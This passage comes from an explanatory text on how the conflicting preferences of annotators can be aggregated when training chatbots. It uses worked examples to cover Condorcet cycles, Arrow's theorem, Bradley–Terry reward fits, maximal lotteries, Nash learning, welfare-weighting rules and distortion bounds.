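Mistaking components for groups can also change what a chatbot says. Wu and Bodhwani point out that if each component gets equal weight, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even if nobody's opinion changes. Rotating the features can also change the result. With equal weights of 0.5 on Ana and Ben's original features, B beats A by 2 to 1.5. With equal weights on the sum and the difference, A beats B by 2 to 1, although both versions predict the same choices. Averaging Ana's and Ben's own scores gives 1.55 for A and 1.9 for B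 in either version, but that average is fair only if a point on Ana's scale matters as much as a point on Ben's.

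## Whether a conflicting group can be given one consistent ranking

A developer who knows how every person weighs every dimension of a response still has to choose what a shared chatbot will write when those people disagree. Following the majority may not settle the choice, because majorities can contradict one another even when every person's own ranking is consistent.

### A loop made of consistent rankings

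Suppose a widow asks a chatbot whether she will see her husband again. It could give a religious answer, give a secular answer, or ask what she believes. Three equally large groups of annotators rank these responses:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Religious | Question | Secular |
| 2 | Question | Secular | Religious |
| 3 | Secular | Religious | Question |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer the religious answer over the question, groups 1 and 2 prefer the question over the secular answer, and groups 2 and 3 prefer the secular answer over the religious one. Each response therefore loses to another by two to one, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle.

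No scalar score can reproduce these majorities, for the same reason that none can reproduce one person's preferences when they form a loop: the religious answer would have to score higher than itself. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give a version of the proof for Bradley–Terry scores in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Odds of two to one require a score difference of ln 2, so the three differences around the loop should add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. But each score appears in that sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus, so the sum is always zero.

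The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If the starting model usually gives secular answers, as most models do, the widow will probably get one, although two thirds of the annotators would prefer the chatbot to ask her what she believes.

Group 3 is essential to the cycle. The responses fit on a line from religious to secular, with the question in the middle, and groups 1 and 2 like a response less the further it is from their favourite. Group 3 wants a direct answer, so it ranks the question last. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majorities can't form a cycle if everyone's preferences fit a single line as those of groups 1 and 2 do.

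### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any aggregation rule could avoid such trouble. He considered rules that turn people's rankings into a collective one, and set these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a result whatever rankings people have.
- **Collective rationality:** the collective ranking is complete and transitive, with ties allowed.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
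- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
- **No dictator:** there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when a finite group ranks three or more options.

A slightly weaker result has a short proof. Suppose a rule treats all people alike and all responses alike. Each pair in the widow's example splits two to one, so by independence the rule must settle all three pairs in the same way. Ranking the majority's choice higher in every pair creates a loop, and ranking it lower creates the reverse loop, so the rule must call every two-to-one split a tie.

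If the groups change their rankings to religious–question–secular, question–religious–secular and religious–secular–question, the religious answer beats the question two to one, and the question beats the secular answer two to one. The rule therefore treats both pairs as ties, and transitivity makes the religious and secular answers tie as well. But all three groups now prefer the religious answer to the secular one, so the rule violates unanimity. Arrow's theorem also covers rules that favour some people or some responses, as long as nobody is a dictator.

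A Bradley–Terry fit violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the ideal case, it ranks responses by Borda score, which depends on how each response compares with all the others. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The fit puts B first. If half of the larger group moved C above B, the fit would put A first, even though no annotator changed their preference between A and B.

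Borda's defenders can argue that this use of C is reasonable, since someone who ranks C between A and B may care more about the difference between A and B than someone who ranks them next to each other. This defence is weaker for chatbots, where C is an option only because a language model happened to generate it.

Aggregation remains possible despite the theorem. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) say in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the general lesson of the research since Arrow is to weaken the independence condition, which makes many rules available. A developer could also consider only questions where preferences fit along a line, use information about how strongly people feel, which Arrow's rules ignore, or assign probabilities to the options instead of ranking them.

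The available rules can disagree, though. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options. Four voters rank them A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A. Majorities prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8.

| Rule | How it works here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, for totals of 20, 24 and 25 | C, B, A |
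| Instant runoff | Removes C, which has the fewest first places, after which A beats B | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Ignores the narrowest majority, which is for A over B | B, C, A |

Each rule picks a different winner from the same votes. A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model to these voters' comparisons has in effect chosen C.

### Scores that overrule everyone

Borda at least satisfies unanimity, and so does a Bradley–Terry fit that can give each response any score. A real reward model can't set each score freely, because it calculates them all from the same parameters. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, a linear reward, which scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that fitting one can put B above A even when everyone prefers A to B.

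Linear rewards can't produce every ranking. If three responses differ in only one feature, with values of 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can rank them in increasing or decreasing order, but it can't put the middle one first, even if everybody likes it best.

The unanimity failure is less obvious, because it can happen even when a linear reward could satisfy everyone on the pair in question. Suppose responses have two features, detail and warmth. The larger camp, with 75% of annotators, gives detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 3. The smaller camp gives detail a weight of −1 and ignores warmth. Everyone compares every pair, and a Bradley–Terry fit learns one pair of weights for the whole population:

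| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to larger camp | Value to smaller camp | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 1.40 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.85 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.003 |

Both camps prefer D to C, but C gets the higher score. The fitted weights are about 0.55 for detail and 0.29 for warmth, so D loses more for having less detail than it gains for being warmer.

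Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain this kind of failure as comparisons competing to influence weights of limited size. The camps disagree about the other five pairs, and every large score difference between two disputed responses adds heavily to the loss when the minority's choices contradict it, which limits how large the weights can be. The fitted weights then depend most on comparisons between very different responses, or in directions that occur often. C and D are so similar that ranking them the wrong way round adds almost nothing to the loss.

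Ge and colleagues proved that the failure occurs for a wide class of convex losses, so replacing Bradley–Terry with another common loss doesn't prevent it. Training only on each pair's majority choice doesn't prevent it either, because this treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one. When no linear reward fits all the majorities, the learned reward must contradict at least one of them, and that one may be unanimous.

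Their remedy fills the ranking from the top down. Each position goes to the response that beats the most others by majority vote, among those a linear reward can place there without contradicting any unanimous preference. The resulting ranking satisfies unanimity, and it agrees with every majority preference whenever a linear reward can. But the remedy assumes that each annotator's own ranking comes from a linear reward, which may not be true.

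Hollender and Kraiczy found that unanimity can still fail with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upwards. For linear rewards, changing the data so that comparisons point in every direction equally often and all have the same length prevents any kind of difference from dominating the fit. Unanimity then holds under suitable assumptions, but agreement with the majorities can still fail.

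They also argue that unanimity matters most when the "voters" are principles, as in methods where developers write standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Two or three principles often agree completely, while large groups of people rarely do. A failure of unanimity would then give the higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

These proofs need only one misranked pair, which does little harm if the two responses are nearly identical. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measured how often linear rewards fail on real preferences. Its data came from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for groups discussing political questions. Five people had ranked four statements on each question, and the researchers combined 500 questions at a time.

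An ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. The overall rate was 17.5%, so about a quarter of the pairs must have been unanimous.

Nasipuri and colleagues' method first drops enough majority preferences to break any cycles. It then adds a correction to each response's linear score, keeping the corrections as small as possible while satisfying all the remaining preferences. A new response has no correction and is scored by the linear part alone, so the method also penalises the linear part for each preference it gets wrong. The linear part alone reversed 0.4% of the unanimous preferences and 1.4% of all the preferences the method was meant to satisfy.

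The linear form therefore did not force most of the ordinary fit's failures. But Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals among the same preferences they had used for fitting, and each statement had 768 features, which lets a linear reward fit many different rankings. They prove that a linear reward can produce any ranking of n responses if there are at least n − 1 features and the features aren't specially aligned. The low reversal rates don't show that the method would rank new statements better.

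### Near-copies and what counts as different

Language models often generate several versions of one answer. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proves that adding a near-copy to the comparisons can substantially change a standard Bradley–Terry fit, even though the copy provides almost no new information about anyone's preferences.

In the widow's example, all three responses are tied. Suppose the developer adds a slightly reworded copy of the secular answer, and annotators split evenly between the two versions. The question now beats two opponents and loses to one, so its average share rises from 50% to 56%. The religious answer now loses to two opponents, so its share falls to 44%. The question scores about 0.17 above the secular answers and 0.34 above the religious one. If β is 10 and the responses start out equally likely, the trained policy asks the question nearly 30 times as often as it gives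 the religious answer. Adding a second religious answer instead would have put the secular answer first.

To correct this, the paper weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses it represents. A response's weight is the probability that a random point in that space is closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. If the three original answers each had a weight of one third, the two versions of the secular answer would now have about one sixth each. Together they would count as much as the single secular answer did before, so the tie would return.

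In a case study, language-model annotators judged answers to a single prompt. The researchers fitted both methods to the data with and without added near-copies, and the copies affected the standard fit much more than the weighted one.

The guarantee requires nearby responses to have similar appeal. A poor measure of distance could treat "You can take ibuprofen with warfarin" and "you can't take ibuprofen with warfarin" as copies because their wording is almost identical. Halpern and colleagues point out that the method moves the difficulty from finding duplicates to defining closeness. A bizarre response with nothing similar near it would also get a large weight, although few people would want a chatbot to give it.

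The choice of features also determines which conflicts a reward model can detect. Dong and colleagues divide the model's excess loss, or how much worse its predictions are than the true shares, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same, and the agreement cost comes from trying to fit one score to the distinctions that remain.

Suppose the features record only whether the chatbot answers the widow or asks what she believes. The religious and secular answers are then indistinguishable. One beats the question two to one and the other loses to it two to one, so together they appear to tie with it, and the features hide the cycle. A single score can fit the preferences as these features show them, but its average loss per comparison is 0.057 higher than if it matched the real shares. That difference is the embedding loss, which falls to zero if the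 features distinguish all three responses. A single score then cannot fit the cycle, however, so the agreement cost is 0.057.

Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features reduce the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost. They observed both effects in datasets including people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi. The total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

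Dong and colleagues' conclusion that a richer representation can be worse overall needs a qualification. If new features only add distinctions, the best possible score fits at least as well as before, because the reward model could ignore them. In the example, the total misfit is 0.057 either way. If the total rises, something else must be the cause, such as imperfect training or the limit their theorem places on the scores. Their results are better evidence that richer features reveal conflicts than that developers should hide them.

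### Comparing pairs directly

A developer who wants to keep a cycle in the model can stop giving each response a score. A general preference model takes two responses and predicts the chance that people prefer one to the other. Yifan Zhang and colleagues proposed an efficient form in 2025, in which each response gets a vector. In the simplest version the vector has two numbers, and the chance of preferring y to z is

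P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(y₁z₂ − y₂z₁)))

Swapping the responses changes the sign of y₁z₂ − y₂z₁, so the two chances always add up to 100%. The widow's three responses could have these vectors:

| Response | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 0.895 | 0 |
| Question | −0.447 | 0.775 |
| Secular | −0.447 | −0.775 |

When the religious answer is compared with the question, the formula gives 0.895 × 0.775 − 0 × (−0.447), which is about 0.69, or ln 2. The predicted share preferring the religious answer is therefore two thirds. The other two pairs give the same result, so the model reproduces the cycle exactly. The three vectors point 120 degrees apart, and each response beats the next one around the circle.

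If every vector has the form (score, 1), then y₁z₂ − y₂z₁ is the difference between the scores, which gives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case. Unlike scores on named dimensions, the numbers in the general case don't measure how good a response is in any respect, and their weighted sum would not be meaningful.

Zhang and colleagues built preference cycles from existing ratings by applying different criteria to different pairs of responses. Their model learned the cycles, while Bradley–Terry reward models did little better than guessing. It also beat them on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. The RewardBench result is little evidence about cycles, because each pair in that test has a designated better response, and a more flexible model may predict it better for reasons unrelated to cycles.

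An accurate comparison model still doesn't determine what the chatbot should write. In the widow's example, it correctly predicts that a majority would object to each of the three responses.

### A mix that no alternative beats

One answer is to assign each response a probability. These probabilities form a maximal lottery if a response drawn from them has, on average, a majority margin of at least zero against a response drawn from any other set of probabilities. The majority margin is the share of people who prefer the first response minus the share who prefer the second. A maximal lottery always exists. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s.

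In the widow's example, let the probabilities of the religious answer, the question and the secular answer be p, q and s. Every margin is one third in one direction or the other. It's enough to check the mix against each single response:

- Against the religious answer, the average margin is (s − q)/3, so s must be at least q.
- Against the question, it is (p − s)/3, so p must be at least s.
- Against the secular answer, it is (q − p)/3, so q must be at least p.

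All three conditions hold only if p, q and s are equal, so the chatbot gives each response a third of the time.

In any cycle of three, the maximal lottery picks each option with a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so unequal majorities give unequal probabilities. Among Conitzer and colleagues' 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7, so the lottery picks A with a probability of 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. C is the Borda winner because it beats A by a wide margin, but it is the lottery's least likely choice because it loses to B, which the lottery picks most often.

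A maximal lottery always picks a response that beats every other by a majority, so it doesn't give every group its share. If 51% of people prefer a religious answer and 49% a secular one, a chatbot using the lottery gives the religious answer every time. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the total probability of picking that response or one of its copies, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still affect the lottery, however close they are.

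Nash learning from human feedback, proposed by Rémi Munos and colleagues in 2023, applies the idea to training. Two policies play a game in which each writes a response to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the predicted chance that people prefer its response. Training aims for the policy whose worst payoff against any opponent is as high as possible. For one prompt and a fixed list of responses, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, this policy is the maximal lottery. In practice, developers keep the penalty, and because nobody can list every possible response, they train a policy against versions of itself.

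Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. A larger language model judged the summaries and preferred those from their best versions to those from ordinary RLHF. The task wasn't designed to contain cycles, so this result shows that the method can work but doesn't show that it handles conflict better. Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested conflict more directly in 2025, using preferences constructed for the purpose. Their Nash-trained models followed majorities more reliably than RLHF and were less affected by adding irrelevant responses. When the preferences formed a cycle, the models spread probability across the responses in it. These experiments confirm that the mathematical results hold in training, but they don't establish whether people would be happier with the chatbot.

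Randomising gives some people a response they reject, but a fixed response doesn't reduce the number of such people. In the widow's example, if the chatbot always gives the religious answer, group 2, which is a third of the population, always gets its last choice. With a lottery, everyone has a one-in-three chance of getting their last choice, so the same number of disappointments is spread evenly over the groups. Conitzer and colleagues add that always giving the same answer to a controversial question can be unfair, because any one answer leaves out some considerations on one side.

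An even spread of answers matters less to someone who asks only once. The widow may not be comforted to learn that a different draw would have given her the answer she wanted. People may also object to the arbitrariness, especially if neighbours who ask the same question get opposite advice. Choosing at random between a warning and reassurance would be indefensible for the daughter asking about ibuprofen and warfarin, but mainly because the two responses disagree about a fact, which a vote shouldn't settle.

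Developers can often avoid the lottery. If the widow has mentioned her church, the chatbot doesn't need a collective ranking of the three responses. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest rules that choose several answers, which the chatbot could present together. Another response could briefly set out the religious and secular views and then ask the widow what she believes. It might beat all three of the original responses, in which case the cycle would no longer matter, or everyone might dislike it. Developers would have to add it to the comparisons to find out.

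### How often majorities form cycles

The case for these methods is weaker if cycles are rare. Theory alone can't settle how rare they are, because that depends on how people's preferences vary. If each person ranks three options completely at random, majorities form a cycle about 8.8% of the time in a large group. As the number of options grows, a cycle somewhere among them becomes almost certain. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Liu and colleagues which also implies that cycles become nearly certain in a random model. But real preferences aren't random, since people who share an outlook tend to rank options in similar ways, and preferences that fit a line produce no cycles.

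The best evidence comes from elections. Adrian van Deemen reviewed published studies in 2014 and found cycles in 25 of 265 elections, or 9.4%. This is probably an overestimate, since researchers are more likely to write about an election that contains a cycle. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found cycles in 17% of its polls with at least 10 voters but in only about 2% of those with at least 100. Many cycles in small groups may therefore be due to chance in who voted.

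Cycles are harder to count in preference data for chatbots. A researcher needs several people to compare at least three responses to the same prompt, but a typical dataset records only one comparison per prompt. A different person may also judge each pair, which can create false cycles. If three responses are equally popular and a separate annotator judges each pair, the three choices form a cycle a quarter of the time.

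Dong and colleagues' agreement cost is above zero whenever Bradley–Terry scores can't match the shares exactly, so it isn't a count of cycles either. For example, if 75% of annotators rank three responses in one order and 25% rank them in reverse, the cost is above zero even though there is no cycle.

If chatbot preferences resemble votes in large elections, a developer will rarely see a cycle among three clearly different responses. Near-identical responses and disagreements between Borda and majority rule can occur without a cycle, so they are likely to affect far more prompts.

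## Weighing one person's gain against another's loss

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only people's rankings. If a developer also knows how much each person gains or loses from each response, she can add up the amounts and rank the responses by their totals, which can't produce a cycle. But she has to decide how to put different people's gains and losses on the same scale, and she can't work that out from pairwise comparisons alone.

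### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
2. Society's preferences between the same gambles satisfy them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society.

Harsanyi proved that society must then rank gambles by the expected value of

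W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

where u₁ to uₙ are the people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and a₁ to aₙ are fixed weights. The weights are all positive if society also prefers one gamble to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Everyone accepts the same chances, so people can't agree for incompatible reasons, as the shopkeeper and the resident did about the bypass.

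An example with two people shows why the result is a sum. Let W be 0 when both have a utility of 0, a₁ when the first person has 1 and the second has 0, and a₂ when the reverse is true. A coin toss between the last two outcomes gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, and its expected W is (a₁ + a₂)/2. A coin toss between 1 for both and 0 for both also gives each person 0.5, so by premise 3 it must have the same expected W. W is therefore a₁ + a₂ when both people have 1, so it includes no bonus for their doing equally well.

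The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney, and society is indifferent about which of them gets it. The Independence axiom then implies that society is also indifferent between giving it to the first patient and tossing a coin, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

Amartya Sen in 1976 and John Weymark in 1991 accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total welfare. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities represent a person's choices among gambles and may not measure how well off she is. Suppose people are cautious, and the utility that explains their choices is the square root of their welfare. Two people with welfare of 9 and 1 have utilities of 3 and 1, while two people with welfare of 4 each have utilities of 2 and 2. With equal weights, W is 4 in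 both cases, although total welfare is 10 in the first and 8 in the second.

Harsanyi thought that the risks a person will run for something show how much she wants it. This may be a reasonable way to measure welfare, but it is an extra assumption that his theorem doesn't prove.

### Comparing one person's units with another's

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Suppose the daughter gains 1 if the chatbot urges her to take her mother to a doctor, and the mother loses 1. With equal weights, the total is zero. But a von Neumann–Morgenstern function has no fixed unit, so we can multiply the mother's by 10 and it will still represent the same preferences. Her loss is then 10, and the total is −9. To choose the weights, someone has to judge whether the mother minds the advice more than the daughter wants it. That can't be inferred from their choices between gambles, because each woman's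 choices show only how her own gains and losses compare with one another.

A common shortcut is to rescale everyone's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. This gives a person who barely cares as much influence as one who cares deeply. It also makes the result depend on which options are on the list. If the developer adds a response that the mother finds appalling, the differences between her scores for the other responses shrink, and she has less influence over the choice among them.

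Bradley–Terry scores may seem to have a common unit already, since a gap of ln 3 means a 75% chance of choosing the higher-scoring response, whoever is choosing. But the size of the gap reflects how consistently a person chooses. Suppose someone prefers y to z with probability

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(u(y) − u(z))))

where u is her utility and s measures how reliably she chooses what is better for her. A model fitted to her choices can recover s multiplied by u, but it can't separate the two.

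Suppose the mother's stake is 10 and her s is 0.1, perhaps because she answers while tired, and the daughter's stake is 1 and her s is 3. The mother chooses her preferred response 73% of the time and the daughter chooses hers 95% of the time. Their score gaps are 1 and 3, so adding the scores favours the daughter, although her mother has ten times as much at stake. If someone always chose bullet points over paragraphs, even if they cared very little about the difference, the fitted gap would grow without limit unless the developer penalised large scores.

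### Sum, product and minimum

Even when people's utilities are comparable, a developer has to decide how to combine them. Halpern and colleagues give a case in which one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The product in the table multiplies the utilities of one person from each half.

| Response | First half | Second half | Average | Product | Minimum |
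|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Unequal | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Both responses have the same sum, but the equal one has the higher product and the higher minimum. The unequal response would have the higher sum if it were worth more than 3 to the first half, and the higher product if it were worth more than 4. No gain for the first half alone would give it the higher minimum.

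Besides his theorem, Harsanyi had a simpler argument for adding up utilities. Someone who had an equal chance of being any member of the population would want the highest average utility, because that is her own expected utility. The main objection is that the sum ignores who bears the losses. If a joke gives 1,000 users a gain of 1 each and one user a loss of 900, telling it increases the sum. John Rawls, the political philosopher, objected that utilitarians treat a population like a single person. A single person can accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but the user who loses 900 gets nothing in return.

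The product comes from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining. Its advantage is that nobody has to compare the units of different people's utilities. If the second half's utilities were ten times as large, both products would be too, and the equal response would still win. But the result depends on where each person's zero is. Adding 2 to the second half's utilities doesn't change anyone's preferences, but the products become 2 × 4 = 8 for the equal response and 3 × 3 = 9 for the unequal one, so the unequal response wins. Nash set each person's zero at what they would get if bargaining failed. A chatbot's developer could set it at the value of the starting model's answer or of no answer at all, and the two choices could favour different responses.

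Choosing the response that maximizes the minimum utility is the easiest rule to justify to people who do badly, because every alternative would leave somebody at least as badly off as the worst-off user is now. But this rule would give up any benefit to a million users for the slightest gain to the worst-off one. She may also be someone whom no response pleases much, in which case her slight preferences would determine the response for everyone. Rawls is the philosopher most associated with this kind of rule, but he applied it to how a society's basic institutions distribute things like income and wealth, not to the utility from individual decisions.

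The product and the minimum both conflict with Harsanyi's premises. Suppose a third response is worth 1 to the first half and 3 to the second. A coin toss between the two unequal responses gives everyone an expected utility of 2. A developer who applies the product to expected utilities scores the toss at 4 and each unequal response at 3. She then prefers the toss to either response, although she considers the two responses equally good. This violates Independence in the same way as Diamond's coin toss.

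If she instead calculates the product for each outcome and averages the results, the toss scores 3. A response worth 1.9 to everyone would score 3.61 and win, although everyone would prefer the toss. Using the minimum instead of the product causes the same problem. These cases matter for language models because a policy is a lottery over responses. A policy can look fair when the developer averages over its responses, even though each user may see only one.

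A developer can also choose something between the sum and the minimum. Park and colleagues describe a family of rules that combine people's scores by

(1/α) × ln(average of e^(α × score))

As α approaches 0, this approaches the ordinary average, and as α becomes very negative, it approaches the minimum. With α = −1, the unequal response scores 1.57 and the equal one 2. With α = 1, the unequal response scores 2.43 and the equal one still scores 2, so a positive α rewards inequality. These rules let a developer decide how much extra weight worse-off people get, but unless α is 0, people's scores must have comparable zero points as well as comparable units.

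### How much welfare comparisons can lose

These rules require utilities, while annotators usually provide only choices. Two populations can have the same share of people preferring each response but differ in total welfare. Inconsistent choices reveal a little about the strength of preferences, because a person picks the response they prefer more reliably when the preference is strong. Halpern and colleagues explain that average win rates would identify the response with the highest total welfare only if the chance of choosing a response rose linearly with the strength of preference. The logistic curve instead flattens as preferences get stronger.

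Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and s is about 4.6 for everyone, so that a user picks a response worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time. Suppose also that 18.7% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Users' choices then split evenly between any two responses, as they would if nobody had preferences. But A's average utility is 0.187, compared with 0.081 for each of the other responses.

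Because the curve flattens, the win rate understates how much more some people have at stake. A utility difference of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the better response from 50% to 61%, and a difference of 1 raises it to 99%. An A supporter with ten times as much at stake therefore moves the win rate only about four times as far. If the minority had loved B instead, the data would look exactly the same, so no method could do better than guess which response to favour.

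Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss. A method's distortion is the worst-case value of

(highest average utility a permitted policy could give) / (average utility the trained policy gives)

over all populations, with an unlimited number of comparisons. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

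The researchers compared RLHF with Nash learning, which trains a policy to do as well as possible against any rival policy. Their symbol for s is β, but this β is unrelated to the one that controls how far a policy drifts from its starting model.

| Method | No limit on drift | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least (½ + o(1))s | At least (½ + o(1))s |
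| Nash learning | (½ + o(1))s | (½ + o(1))s |
| RLHF | At least (1 − o(1))s, at most O(s²) | At least e^(Ω(s)) |

Here o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as s grows, O(s²) means at most a constant times s², and e^(Ω(s)) means exponential growth. Nash learning's distortion grows in proportion to s, and no method can guarantee less when each person makes one comparison. RLHF's distortion is at least about twice as large without a limit on drift, and can grow exponentially with such a limit. If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound.

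The exact bound for Nash learning is (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)), which is 2.34 when s is 4.6. Average utility is therefore at least 43% of the highest possible, which Gölz and colleagues consider a reasonable worst-case guarantee. The upper bound for RLHF without a limit on drift is the square of that number, about 5.5. Its proof involves converting win rates into utilities twice, because Borda scores compare each response with an average opponent. The proof for Nash learning needs only one conversion, since it compares the policy directly with the best one.

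The exponential result comes from a population in which one group is very small. Numbers for s = 4.6 show how it works:

| Response | Value to 95% of users | Value to 5% of users | Average value | Share of wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 5.0% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.9% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | – |

If C appears in the comparisons 100 times as often as A or B, the scores of A and B depend almost entirely on how they do against C, and B scores higher. This is harmless if the policy can always give C, but if the starting model almost never writes C, the limit on drift from that model can prevent the policy from giving it. The policy then favours B over A, although A is worth four times as much on average.

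This result requires the compared responses to differ greatly from what the starting model writes. Developers often have the model write the responses that annotators compare, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion is in that case. In their theorems, they also give every user the same s and measure everyone's utility on the same scale from 0 to 1, so they assume that utilities are comparable between people. If the tired mother and the consistent daughter had different values of s, the bounds wouldn't apply directly.

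The results also apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than another model. They are especially concerned because Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, so the pairs of models it shows aren't drawn independently.

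### Asking each person more

Asking each person to make two comparisons instead of one can show whether a response is a compromise or divisive, provided the developer records which answers came from the same person. As an earlier example showed, every pair of responses A, B and C can split evenly both in a population where A is everyone's second choice and in one where half rank A first and half rank it last. Suppose the developer asks each person to compare A with B and A with C. In the first population, A wins exactly one of the two comparisons for everyone, while in the second it wins both for half the people and neither for the rest.

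Asking each person to judge the same pair twice can also distinguish indifference from strong disagreement. If people are indifferent and choose at random, they repeat their answer half the time. If they are evenly divided between strong preferences and choose the option they prefer 99% of the time, they repeat their answer 98% of the time. People may remember their first answer, however, so a developer would need to use different pairs that test the same preference.

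Halpern and colleagues report that two research teams proved that a developer with only one comparison per person can't determine which response an egalitarian rule should favour. Two comparisons per person are enough, under mild conditions, to work out how common each type of person is. The developer could then apply any rule based on people's utilities, such as their sum, product or minimum.

Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved a similar result for questions that ask which of three responses is best. In the example above, nobody in the first population would choose A, while half of the second would. A pairwise comparison can't reveal this difference, because it doesn't show where a person who prefers A to B would rank C.

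Collecting this information isn't enough if the developer then pools it. Gölz and colleagues show that even with several comparisons per person, their lower bound applies to RLHF, Nash learning and many other methods. It covers any method that, when choosing among m responses, gives a probability of at most 1/m to a response that loses every majority vote. In the earlier case, if the minority that loves A were slightly smaller, A could lose every majority vote and still have the highest average value. A method that tracked each person's answers might discover that minority.

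The time a person takes to choose may also indicate how strongly she feels, as Halpern and colleagues note, but a quick choice could come from a fast or careless reader rather than a strong preference. None of these methods solves the problem of units, since someone who chooses more consistently or more quickly doesn't necessarily care more.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues, who proved a lower bound on what a group can lose from sharing a reward model, apply the minimum rule to groups. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, looks for the policy that maximises

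minimum over groups of [average score from the group's reward model − (1/β) × KL(policy, starting model)]

One method sorts users into groups and fits a reward model to each. At every step of training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and adjusts the policy to raise that amount. Group size has no effect on the objective. Suppose pupils want only simple explanations and doctoral students want only technical ones, and both value their preferred kind at 1 and the other at 0. Ignoring the penalty, the ideal policy gives each kind half the time, even if there are ten pupils for every doctoral student. A response worth 0.6 to both groups would be better, because each group otherwise averages 0.5.

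The researchers tested the method on three datasets, each with two groups of GPT-4-simulated users whose preferences differed. Each group had 30 users for training and 10 for testing, and after four rounds the algorithm had assigned all of them to the correct group. GPT-4 also judged how often the trained policies' answers beat those of the starting model, Tulu2-7B.

| Dataset and group | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
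|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset, group A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| First dataset, group B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second dataset, group A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Second dataset, group B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third dataset, group A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Third dataset, group B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

On the first dataset, of simple and technical explanations, MaxMin-RLHF reached win rates against the starting model of 57.5% and 60% for the two groups. A single reward model trained on ten times as many users from group A as from group B led to 55.1% and 45.1%. Both groups can gain at once, even when they want different things, because the starting model could improve in ways both groups like.

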